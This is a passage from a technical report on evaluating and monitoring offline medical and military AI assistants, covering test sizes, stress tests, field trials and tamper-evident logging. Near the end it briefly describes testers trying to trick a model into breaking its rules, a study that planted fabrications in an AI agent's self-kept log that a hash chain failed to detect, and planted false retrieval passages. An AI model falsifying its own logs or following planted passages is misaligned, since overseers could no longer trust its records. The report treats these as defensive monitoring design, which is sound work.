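| As many passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Multi-step search raised accuracy by 2.1 points over single search, but it also raised dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points, back to the level without any documents. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still choose it. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

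The title claims somewhat more than these figures support. Accuracy and high-risk errors mostly improved together, and the two kinds of search differ by only 0.7 points in high-risk errors, which is one or two questions in 200. The radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the right answers, so a real search could not be expected to match them. Wind and colleagues also attribute 43 percent of the variation in accuracy to the condition and 9 percent to the model family, but two of the six conditions nearly reveal the answer. The labels are uncertain too, since a second reader agreed with only 60 percent of the high-risk ones. Wind and colleagues are still right that a hospital should measure harmful errors on its own cases, and do so again after a model upgrade.

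The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models had no documents to consult, 15 of the 200 questions produced nearly half of all high-risk errors, calculated from the published counts. Asking a model up to 20 times and taking the majority answer hardly helped. When the researchers had three models vote, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6 percent of questions. A developer who finds questions like these should keep them and test every new version on them.

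### How many test questions are enough?

If each answer has a probability p of being dangerous, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with such a result at 95 percent confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

When MAM-AI was tested with the app's instructions on 312 Kenyan cases, one answer was flagged as dangerous, but a second model classified the flag as a false alarm. If the second model was right, the test found no dangerous answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 3/312, or about 1 percent. At the 5,000 questions a day in the example above, that would mean about 50 dangerous answers a day.

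To show that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without one. If one dangerous answer occurred, the developer would need about 47,000 trials. At 43 seconds per answer, one tablet running continuously would finish 30,000 trials in 15 days, and ten tablets would finish in a day and a half. Grading would take longer, because a clinician who spent three minutes on each answer would need 1,500 hours.

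An LLM judge is faster but misses some errors. If it catches a share s of the dangerous answers, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). If the judge catches 68 percent of them, as gpt-oss-120b did with unmet criteria, the limit for MAM-AI rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, and the number of trials needed rises from 30,000 to 44,000.

Rewording old questions is a cheap way to get more trials, but those trials are not independent. If a developer tests m versions of each question and the results for those versions have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth only about

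n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 questions in 100 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 trials are worth about 600, which can rule out a rate of 0.5 percent but not 1 in 10,000.

Few developers could afford a full test for every release. It may be cheaper to limit the ways the model can cause harm. If the app displays doses from a fixed table instead of letting the model write them, a pharmacist can check every entry, and testers can concentrate on whether the app picks the right entry.

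### Benchmark questions and field questions

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Ren had no such sample, because a funding delay stopped the planned study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The Kenyan cases are the closest substitute, but they cover primary care in general, including burns and a child who has swallowed a coin. They are also carefully written, whereas a nurse in the middle of a delivery may type four words and misspell one. Ren found that changing a single term could bring up different passages and a much vaguer answer. The radiology questions are even further from practice, because they list the right answer among the options.

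Of the four military sets, only the cyber questions were written entirely by a person. FitzGerald and colleagues said in 2025 that they were preparing an entirely human-written set for combat medics. This would be an improvement, but an expert writing at a desk may still miss questions that a medic would ask while treating a casualty.

Developers can collect real questions before the assistant exists by asking nurses or medics to write down what they would have asked it during a few weeks of shifts or an exercise. Developers should draw the test questions at random from these notes, because deliberately difficult questions help find faults but don't show how often users will meet those faults.

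### Stress tests

Most published tests use a cool device, short written questions in English and documents assumed to be current. The tests below change one condition at a time. Testers should also combine conditions, because phones are often both hot and low on battery at the end of a shift.

| Condition | Test | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Ask 20 questions in a row at ward temperature | Answers arrive too late, or the app closes |
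| Low battery | Repeat at 15 percent charge with power saving on | Slower answers or a lost conversation |
| Long conversation | Continue past the context limit | Garbled text, or an allergy mentioned early drops out |
| Noisy speech | Dictate doses over recorded ward or vehicle noise | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" |
| Local language | Ask in Swahili, and in Swahili mixed with English | A missed emergency or a wrong dose |
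| Outdated documents | Store an old dose beside the current one | The answer gives the old dose without a warning |

The best evidence concerns heat. In a room at 22 °C, with one second between answers, the iPhone 16 Pro that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested lost about 40 percent of its speed within three answers. The Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15 percent over 20. A ward in Zanzibar may be much hotter. Ren let the tablet rest for 10 seconds between runs and did not measure the effect of sustained use. If a cheaper phone takes twice as long as Ren's tablet and heat slows it by 40 percent, an answer that took the tablet 43 seconds will take the phone almost two and a half minutes.

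Heat should slow an assistant's answers without changing their content, unless the app reacts to the heat. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests switching to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. This would keep the app responsive, but the smaller model would be another configuration to test, and probably a less safe one. The app may also switch back late. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a hot iPhone recovered its speed within minutes, but the only temperature signal that apps can read took 26 minutes to return to normal. Those measurements come from training a model on the phone, which is heavier work than answering questions.

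Testers should also unplug the device. In the test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the laptop's graphics chip could draw only about 35 of its rated 75 watts on battery, and 20 long answers used 12 percent of the charge, a rate at which a full battery would last for about 165 answers. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports that polishing a text on a phone took at least 1.38 times as much power as sending the task to the cloud, so a hybrid assistant may drain the battery faster during an outage, when the user may have nowhere to charge the phone.

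There is less evidence for the other conditions. FitzGerald and colleagues list speech as a feature of their product, but their four test sets contain only written questions. Ren withdrew an early English and Swahili version of MAM-AI's instructions because nobody had evaluated it. Both of the app's models can process several languages, so a nurse who types in Swahili may well get a fluent answer that nobody has tested. The closest evidence on outdated documents is the distracting sentence in the radiology study, which is a mild test because the sentence never changed which answer was right. An outdated dose could do more harm, since MAM-AI's model tends to repeat whatever passage it receives.

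### Secret test sets

Anyone can download Ren's questions and check the marking. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their military test sets hidden, and only US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. They also mention JointStaffBench, which tests knowledge of US joint military publications. People outside the military cannot see its full contents.

There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. An opponent who knew which questions an assistant gets wrong could tell where the unit relying on it is likely to make mistakes. Questions about current tactics may also be sensitive. Hidden questions stay useful for longer, because developers of later models cannot train on them, by accident or on purpose, as they can on Ren's public questions.

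The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether the test's reference answers are right, its questions too easy or its judge too lenient. Wind and colleagues had a second reader label their options and reported how often the two readers disagreed. Nobody outside the US government can check the medic set for similar disagreement, so an allied army considering the product has to trust the vendor.

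The company that sells the model can also see the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues carried out more than 40 training runs and report the scores of several on these same sets, so the company could see which settings did best on them. Choosing among versions this way can inflate the final score, even if nobody intends to cheat.

A government laboratory with security clearance could hold the questions instead and run each vendor's finished product on the actual laptop. It could publish the number of questions, the absolute error rates, the share of dangerous answers and the judge's agreement with human experts without revealing the questions. Hospitals could use a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, with public benchmarks for comparing products and a private set of local cases that no vendor has seen.

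## What has been shown in clinics and military exercises

Tests before release can find faults, but they can't show whether an assistant helps people do better work. That takes evidence from real use, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the assistant at random, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the assistant. In a prospective pilot, people use it in their real work while researchers record what happens, usually without a comparison group. Experts can also rate written answers with no patient or mission involved. A demonstration shows that a system worked at least once, and a vendor's claim depends on trusting the company that sells it.

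The table lists the main evidence from strongest to weakest. The only randomised trial in it tested a cloud system, and the evidence for assistants that ran on a phone or laptop is much weaker.

| Kind of evidence | System and place | Did it run offline? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | AI Consult, Kenya | No | 9,347 patients |
| Prospective pilot | Radiology assistant, Germany | Yes, on a large hospital server | 22 radiologists, one week |
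| Prospective pilot, described by a vendor | EaseHealth, Uganda | Yes, on a phone | 268 health workers, five days |
| Expert rating | Five models, Rwanda | No, the two best are cloud models | 524 question-answer pairs |
| Expert rating | Field Care GPT, United States | Yes, on a laptop | 14 questions, six referees |
| Pilot programme | Battalion computers, US forces in the Pacific | Partly, with most work planned for the cloud | No results reported |
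| Vendor claim | IWS-GPT, United States | Built for offline use | One simulated fault |

### AI Consult in Kenya

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most patients at Penda Health's private clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult tool checks their notes in the electronic patient record as they write. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a critical one.

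*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. This amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Some of this may reflect better record-keeping, because the reviewers could judge only what the officers had written down, and the tool prompts officers to write more. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

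Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate visits. Its ratings showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings. A developer who relies only on an LLM's ratings could therefore overestimate how much an assistant helps.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, so all of an officer's patients were in the same group. Assigning individual patients would have been simpler to analyse, but officers could then have applied what they learned from AI Consult to patients in the group without it.

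The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent). After adjusting for differences among clinics and among officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure.

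The raw count slightly favours the control group and the adjusted result favours the tool. They may differ because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics do worse regardless of who treats them, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

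The trial could have detected only a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a lot to expect from a tool that comments on notes. They estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether the tool prevents a few failures per 1,000 patients, a benefit that would matter to a health ministry.

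### Better notes and uncertain safety

Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the record when the officer had the tool. Prescribing did not clearly improve. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to patients with fever about as often as before, and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition much as colleagues without the tool did.

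The physicians also checked 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92 percent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases, so ignored advice may be one reason the outcome barely changed.

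The paper's abstract calls the assistance "safe", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The results for treatment failure are fairly reassuring, because the interval excludes a rise of more than 8 percent in the odds. The effect on serious harm is much less certain. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and the true odds could be anywhere from 70 percent lower to 94 percent higher with the tool. The reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the similar numbers as proof of equal safety, and cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference would require more than 100,000 patients.

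### What the trial means for an offline assistant

AI Consult sent each officer's notes, without the patient's name, over the internet to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The patient record was also in the cloud, so this was a C0 system. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about assistants that run locally.

The model is one difference. GPT-4o is now old, so a 30B model on a hospital server might do this job equally well, though the trial doesn't show that. A 4B model on a phone is a riskier replacement because such models often leave out key facts.

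AI Consult also runs without being asked, starting a check whenever an officer finishes with one of five fields in the record, from the main complaint to the medicines. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was much less useful. In early tests, officers had often told the patient the plan before the advice arrived, and found it awkward to change it. If a phone took about 40 seconds for each check, five checks would keep it running for more than three minutes of a typical 11-minute visit. MAM-AI avoids this load by running only when asked a question, but it can't help a nurse who doesn't realise she needs to ask one.

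The patients also differed. Agweyu and colleagues excluded routine antenatal visits and people who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. Those are the cases for which a nurse-midwife would most want help. Their clinics were in a city and already audited care and gave staff regular feedback. An assistant could do more good in a rural clinic with lower standards, or more harm if nobody there can catch its mistakes.

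Cost turned out to be a weak reason for going offline. GPT-4o cost about 4 US cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. A clinic with a reliable connection would save very little by avoiding the fee and might have to buy better phones.

The connection helped the team quickly notice and correct an error during the trial. A faulty setting had given some officers in the control group access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits. On phones that rarely connect, the error could have lasted for the whole trial.

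Despite these differences, the trial should lower expectations for offline assistants. Officers had a capable cloud model built into their work, and its advice was mostly sound, but their patients did not clearly do better. A developer whose phone assistant scores well on written questions has even less reason to promise that it will improve patients' health.

### Radiologists on an isolated network

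University Hospital Bonn has the best-documented use of an assistant cut off from the internet. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on a server in the hospital's data centre. Staff reached it over the hospital's network. Firewall rules blocked traffic to the outside, and the software shut itself down if a forbidden connection became possible. The hospital allowed radiologists to enter patient data with names attached, and monitoring found no breach during the pilot.

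DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and ran on a server with eight data-centre graphics cards, far more hardware than a medic's laptop has. Hospitals may soon need much less hardware, since Gemma 4 31B fits on one card and did better than DeepSeek-R1 in the radiology test by Munim and colleagues.

Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them in training, used the assistant for one week in July 2025 whenever they thought it would help. They could choose from ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as correcting a report, translating it or drafting its conclusion. Afterwards they rated each task they had tried and reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if uncorrected.

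| Task | Radiologists who used it | Saw at least one critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a conclusion | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 2 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 |
| Restructuring a CT report | 5 | 1 |
| Correcting language | 13 | 0 |
| Applying a guideline | 10 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for the patient | 7 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 5 | 0 |
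| Translating | 2 | 0 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the assistant is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it writes something new. This is plausible, and drafting conclusions got the lowest quality rating, but the error counts barely support it. Three of 16 radiologists found a critical error in a drafted conclusion and two of 18 found one in a corrected report, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Restructuring a CT report also starts from an existing text, and one of the five radiologists who used the assistant for this found a critical error.

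The zeros in the table are also weak evidence. Even if ten users report no errors, as many as 26 percent of radiologists could still encounter one in a similar week. For translation, the best-rated task, the upper limit is 78 percent because only two people tried it.

These figures cover only people who noticed an error, so they don't measure the share of answers that were wrong. A radiologist who overlooked a mistake could not report it, and no independent expert checked the output. The radiologists also filled in the survey after the week ended, and may have forgotten some errors or misjudged how much time they saved.

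The technical results are more solid. Users typically waited about three seconds for the first word and gave the system's stability a median score of 10 out of 10. But the pilot had at most two simultaneous requests in its busiest hour. The hospital now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees, a far heavier demand than the pilot tested.

### EaseHealth in Uganda

EaseHealth is closer to the nurse-midwife's situation. The Ugandan company Crane AI Labs built it for health workers who may have no senior colleague within reach. It runs entirely on an Android phone, using a further trained and quantized version of MedGemma, Google's 4-billion-parameter medical model, with Uganda's national guidelines as its reference. It lists warning signs and suggests checks but deliberately leaves out doses, which removes one of the most dangerous kinds of error but leaves a question that nurses often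 have unanswered.

Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* is the public account of the app's field test, and it showcases Google's own model. The test took place at 15 health facilities in Luweero District, with ethical approval. Over five days, 268 health workers agreed to take part and the app recorded a little over 87 assessments, all offline. That is roughly one assessment per facility per day, so most of the workers who agreed to take part can't have made one.

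The test shows that health workers can use such an app offline during real work, but not that its advice was right, because the developer has yet to carry out its study of clinical accuracy. Google also reports that better instructions and safety filters cut hallucinations by 62 percent, but gives no starting rate. If the rate started at 50 percent, it would still be 19 percent and the product would be dangerous, whereas a fall from 5 percent to about 2 might be acceptable.

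Google describes one case in detail. During a difficult four-hour delivery, the app flagged a risk of eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy). The midwife checked for it and ruled it out, and the mother delivered safely. Such a tool should prompt a check like this, but the warning was a false alarm, and the delivery might have gone just as well without the app.

Phone hardware was the main obstacle to wider use. EaseHealth took about 40 seconds to answer on a Samsung phone with 8 GB of memory, and most of the health workers' phones had too little memory to run it. The developer is now trying to get the model to run on devices with 4 GB.

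MAM-AI has no comparable field experience, because its planned study in Zanzibar did not take place.

### Expert ratings in Rwanda

Expert ratings are cheaper than pilots and can cover many more questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. Five language models and local clinicians answered them, and experts rated 524 question-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria.

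Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with average scores of 4.49 and 4.48. All five models beat the clinicians on every criterion, and Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but still better than the clinicians. Each model answer cost less than a five-hundredth as much as a clinician's.

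The study did not test an offline assistant. Gemini-2, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini are cloud models. DeepSeek-R1 and the medical model Meditron-70B can be downloaded but are much too large for a phone. Meditron-70B also beat the clinicians, which is somewhat encouraging for a hospital with its own server. The results are much less encouraging for a health worker with a 4B-parameter model, which may also lose more accuracy in a language like Kinyarwanda.

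The ratings also look less impressive next to the Kenyan trial. GPT-4o wrote better answers than clinicians in Rwanda, but giving its advice to clinical officers in Kenya did not measurably reduce treatment failure. The countries and tasks differ, but a good written answer can help a patient only if somebody acts on it and the clinic has the drugs and tests it requires. The same caution applies to the clinicians' ratings of HelpMum's app.

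The questions may be more useful to offline developers than the scores. Like the Kenyan cases in Ren's tests, they came from people who would use such an assistant, but there are far more of them. A developer could test a phone-sized model on the questions before deploying it in the field.

### Field Care GPT

The closest military counterpart is Field Care GPT, from the University of Pittsburgh, which Nam Tran, one of its inventors, presented in August 2026. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) describes how it runs on a powerful laptop with no network connection. It is meant for prolonged field care, in which soldiers have to look after a casualty for a long time because drones or jamming have delayed evacuation. Tran says that the assistant was trained only on 29 selected works of military medicine. This probably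 means that it looks up its answers in them, since 29 documents are too few to teach a language model to write.

In the pilot, the assistant answered 14 questions on injuries such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds. Six referees judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, they accepted 95.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points between referees. Tran calls the goal a "90% solution".

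If every referee rated all 14 answers, these two figures mean that four referees accepted every answer and the other two rejected two each. That makes 80 acceptances out of 84 ratings, or 95.2 percent. All six referees accepted 10 to 12 of the 14 answers, depending on whether the two referees rejected the same ones. According to Tran, the objections concerned wording and the order of the advice, which suggests that the referees saw nothing seriously dangerous.

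Fourteen questions are still very few. Even if none of the answers was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 19 percent. Adding referees makes each judgement more reliable but doesn't test the assistant on any new injuries. Tran's team has started a larger study with 200 questions. If it finds no dangerous answers, the upper limit on the true rate will fall to about 1.5 percent.

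Answers took 48 seconds on average. That is too slow for heavy bleeding, which a medic has to stop at once, but may be fast enough for deciding how to manage pain or prevent infection over the next few hours.

Tran's team also took the laptop to two training courses for police and other responders in California. One simulated an evacuation from a rural area without mobile coverage. The assistant ran alongside the exercise while people gave first aid, and Tran reports no inappropriate answers and no answer slower than 60 seconds. For the other course, which trained dog handlers, Tran reports 100 percent accuracy but not the number of questions. The courses show that the laptop works outdoors without a signal. To find out whether it improves care, the team would have to compare responders who use it with responders who don't.

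### Pilots and exercises in the armed forces

Military planners, like rural clinics, have to deal with distance, but on a larger scale. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes a pilot programme at Special Operations Command Pacific. Its technical chief, Bala Selvam, wants AI tools to reach troops thousands of miles from the nearest data centre. To find out what staff needed computers for, he first took their machines away, put their tasks on whiteboards, and returned each piece of software only when someone could explain what it was for.

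Selvam then worked with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on small computing clusters that would each serve a battalion and replace larger ones built for whole divisions. The smaller clusters would need less power and should be harder for an enemy to target.

Joshua Hobgood of AWS told an audience that the team had planned for the clusters to have a working connection until a conflict began, with most of the AI running in Amazon's cloud. The team later found that smaller models could do more of the work locally, he said. A design like this falls in C1. One risk is that troops who train with the cloud model in peacetime might not use the local one at length until the fighting starts.

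Defense One reports no figures for accuracy, speed or how the clusters performed when they lost their connection. The article says the US military used some of the new data workflows in its war on Iran, but the official it quotes was talking about a central data platform. It is unclear how the battalion clusters will connect to that platform, so this use is not evidence that the clusters work.

Large exercises have produced similar announcements, including Legion Intelligence's about Centurion III. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planning assistant that was part of an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Its designers aim to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but that is not a measured result. It is unclear whether COA-GPT ran offline during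 the exercise.

### Vendors' claims

IWS-GPT is an assistant for people who maintain weapon systems on isolated networks. IESE Solutions (2026), the company that sells it, reports that the assistant found the cause of a simulated fault and suggested repairs in about 15 minutes, compared with about 10 hours for an earlier analysis by hand. The company based the simulation on a real fault it had already solved, so it knew the answer and could choose a case that suited the product. One success also doesn't show how often the assistant would point an engineer to the wrong cause, which could waste more time than the assistant saves.

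The announcement lists "executed fix actions" among the results but also states that the test did not execute any commands. A buyer would want this clarified before connecting the assistant to any system. The product is now listed as "Awardable" in a Pentagon marketplace, which makes it easier for government customers to buy but does not show how often its advice is correct.

Blaze News reports that EdgeRunner AI has given US soldiers its offline chatbot in trials, but gives no results. The chatbot's scores on written questions therefore remain the best evidence for the product.

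All of these military accounts come from people who built, sell or run the systems, though Tran discloses his role as an inventor. Vendors can be right about their products, but whoever runs a field test chooses how long the outage lasts and which failures to report. A government laboratory that holds secret test questions could run field tests too. For example, it could cut the connection without warning halfway through an exercise and have its own medics score the answers the assistant gives after that.

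## Monitoring assistants that cannot report

Field trials last days or months, while an assistant may stay in use for years. A provider can keep checking a connected assistant after release, but an offline device has to keep its own record until it next connects or somebody collects the record by hand.

### What a connected provider sees

Duke University's health system runs Scout, an assistant that searches a patient's record and answers questions with citations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 months of Scout's logs, covering 80,465 requests from 2,635 users. Each log entry links a request to the user, the patient record, the response and its citations.

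Duke could see from these logs that the median response took 40 seconds and the slowest tenth took more than two and a half minutes. It could also see who had stopped using Scout. Searching a patient's entire history cost a median of $1.51 per request, compared with 13 cents for the past 30 days. Duke later replaced the full-history option with a two-year limit. During a security review, monitoring software raised alerts when testers tried to trick the model into breaking its rules.

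The logs did not show whether the answers were right, and Duke measured accuracy in a separate trial. But a connected provider has the answers and can check them at any time.

The company that made an open-weight model usually sees even less of how it is used than the app's developer does. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that there is no central point from which to observe use once people have downloaded the parameters. The company can look for indirect signs, such as misuse of similar models on its own cloud service, but these won't reveal a wrong dose in a Zanzibar clinic.

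### Store-and-forward logging

In store-and-forward monitoring, the device saves a record of each question and sends it later. HelpMum's app, for example, synchronizes when the phone reconnects. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog, which a device can store locally until it has a connection. MedLog has nine fields, applied here to a midwife's phone.

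| MedLog field | What the phone could record |
|---|---|
| Header | Record number, time and device |
| Model | Versions of the model, app and guidelines |
| User | A staff code |
| Target | A patient code, or nothing |
| Inputs | The question and the standing instructions |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved passages and their scores |
| Outputs | The answer or abstention she saw |
| Outcomes | What she did and how the patient fared, if known |
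| Feedback | Her rating or comment |

Noori and colleagues suggest that a clinic with few resources could start by recording only the header, model and outputs. That seems too little for a question-answering app, because a reviewer can't judge a dose without knowing the question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis would also record whether the document bundle passed its security check and the result of each answer check. A reviewer could then work out which guidelines the device held that day and why it answered.

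MedLog starts the record when the question arrives, before the model runs, so a crash still leaves a partial record. This is useful on phones, where Android may close the app when memory runs low. The phone's clock may be wrong after weeks offline, so each record also needs a running number.

The log needs little storage. A MAM-AI question with its passages and answer takes at most about 16 kilobytes, so twenty a day would fill about 4.5 megabytes in two weeks, roughly the size of a photo. The phone should delete a record only after the server confirms receipt. A daily copy on a second device in the clinic would protect the log if the phone breaks.

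Complaints and crash reports should go first, since they are small and may get through during a brief connection. The rest can wait for Wi-Fi. A military unit under radio silence would probably wait until it returns to base and send everything by cable.

An isolated hospital's own staff also have to read the log. Reading a random sample helps them find common faults but rarely uncommon ones. If one answer in 2,000 has a serious fault, a reviewer who reads 100 random answers has a 5 percent chance of seeing one. Reviewers should therefore read every complaint first and use the random sample to look for problems that users don't report.

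### Keeping the log intact

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may try to change the log. A hash chain makes this harder. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different code. Each record's code also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

Anyone who edits an old record must therefore recompute every later code. If someone outside the device holds one of those later codes, the edit will be obvious. Without an outside copy, an attacker can replace the entire log, as both *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *AuthGuard-R* (2026) warn. On a phone that connects every 14 days, up to two weeks of records could change unnoticed. The phone could shorten this period by sending only its latest code between connections, since the code fits in a text message.

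The records on a captured or stolen device need further protection. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites a method that the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed for computers an attacker might take over. The device replaces its secret key after each record and erases the old one. Someone who obtains the current key can forge new records but can't alter earlier ones without detection.

These methods protect the records in the log but can't show that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28. A hospital can keep such a separate log by recording requests as they pass between the ward tablets and the model's server. A single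 phone has no equally independent place to keep one, because the app and its log share the same hardware.

### Patient privacy and captured devices

A midwife's questions to the app may include a patient's name or HIV status. In a small village, a patient's age and a rare complication could identify her even without a name. The safest reports contain only counts, such as how many questions the app declined, but counts can't show whether the app gave a wrong dose.

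A reasonable compromise is to upload the counts and keep the full text encrypted on the phone. Reviewers would request individual records when a count or complaint suggests a problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a design that encrypts the contents by default and lets the operator disclose single events. aiAuthZ limits how long sensitive text exists by erasing the contents of old records but keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified.

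Users should know who will read their questions. Scout's users accept an agreement stating that Duke logs their use for safety monitoring. A nurse who thinks her manager reads everything may stop asking questions that reveal what she doesn't know, which may be the ones she most needs help with.

Military medicine has the same privacy problem. According to *MindGap* (2026), the US defence and veterans' departments restrict sending patients' mental-health data to external servers. A clinic run by either department may therefore have to keep its assistant's logs on its own network, even when it has a good connection.

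A captured laptop could also endanger the unit. An enemy would learn about the unit's losses and plans from its questions about blast injuries, missing blood supplies and evacuation. AuthGuard-R, which covers robots controlled by language models, recommends encrypting sensitive fields and keeping only the evidence an investigation would need.

The laptop could encrypt each record with a public key whose matching private key stays at base, so that neither the medic nor an enemy could read it. The medic still needs the current casualty's conversation, so the laptop would have to keep that readable for a few hours. After a month without a connection, the unit must either carry a month of records or delete evidence of possible faults. Carrying the records seems the better choice if they are encrypted this way.

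### Drift

Drift is a change in the users, the cases or correct practice after testing. Midwives may pass an app to less trained colleagues, a new weapon may cause unfamiliar injuries, or health authorities may revise a dose. An assistant that passed its tests can then give worse answers even though its software hasn't changed.

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four hospital systems, none of which was an offline assistant like those described here. One system, in New York, predicted which patients would miss appointments. During severe weather, more patients missed them and the predictions got worse, with the AUROC falling by up to 0.084 from a modest 0.646.

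Logs can also reveal faults that were present from the start but missed in testing. At a Swiss hospital, a model warned intensive-care staff about patients likely to deteriorate. Its average risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who would deteriorate within 8 hours. A doctor could have mistaken the low score for a sign that the patient was at low risk. Earlier tests had found only a small effect because they excluded moments with missing measurements. The researchers had to know which patients later got worse to find the fault. A midwife's phone rarely has that information.

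*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes checking whether the cases have changed from checking whether the model performs worse. The first check needs only the questions put to the model, while the second also needs correct answers, which may arrive late, cost too much or never become available.

Even the first check works better when logs are combined. Suppose each phone receives 600 questions a month, and the share about heavy bleeding rises from 5 to 6 percent. On one phone, the number of such questions would rise from 30 to 36, which could easily be chance, but across 200 phones it would rise from 6,000 to 7,200, which is very unlikely to be chance.

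A change in correct practice is harder to detect because midwives may keep asking the same questions. Somebody has to watch for new guidelines and compare them with the stored ones.

### Signals the device can compute itself

A device can look for signs of trouble without knowing the correct answers. For example, a sudden rise in the abstention rate may mean that users have started asking about topics the documents don't cover, or that the search index is damaged.

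The abstention rate can also change for harmless reasons. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a 14B model abstained on 22 percent of medical questions with one prompt and on 1 percent when the prompt included worked examples. The developer would therefore need a new baseline after a change to the instructions. A steady rate doesn't prove that the answers are right, because an assistant that confidently gives a wrong dose has not abstained.

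A run of low retrieval scores also suggests that users are asking about topics the documents don't cover. As on the Raspberry Pi, the scores are much less useful for detecting on-topic questions that the documents can't answer. They also don't help detect an outdated guideline, which will score as highly as it did when it was current. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis planted false passages, the best match scored 0.80 on average, well above their threshold of 0.50.

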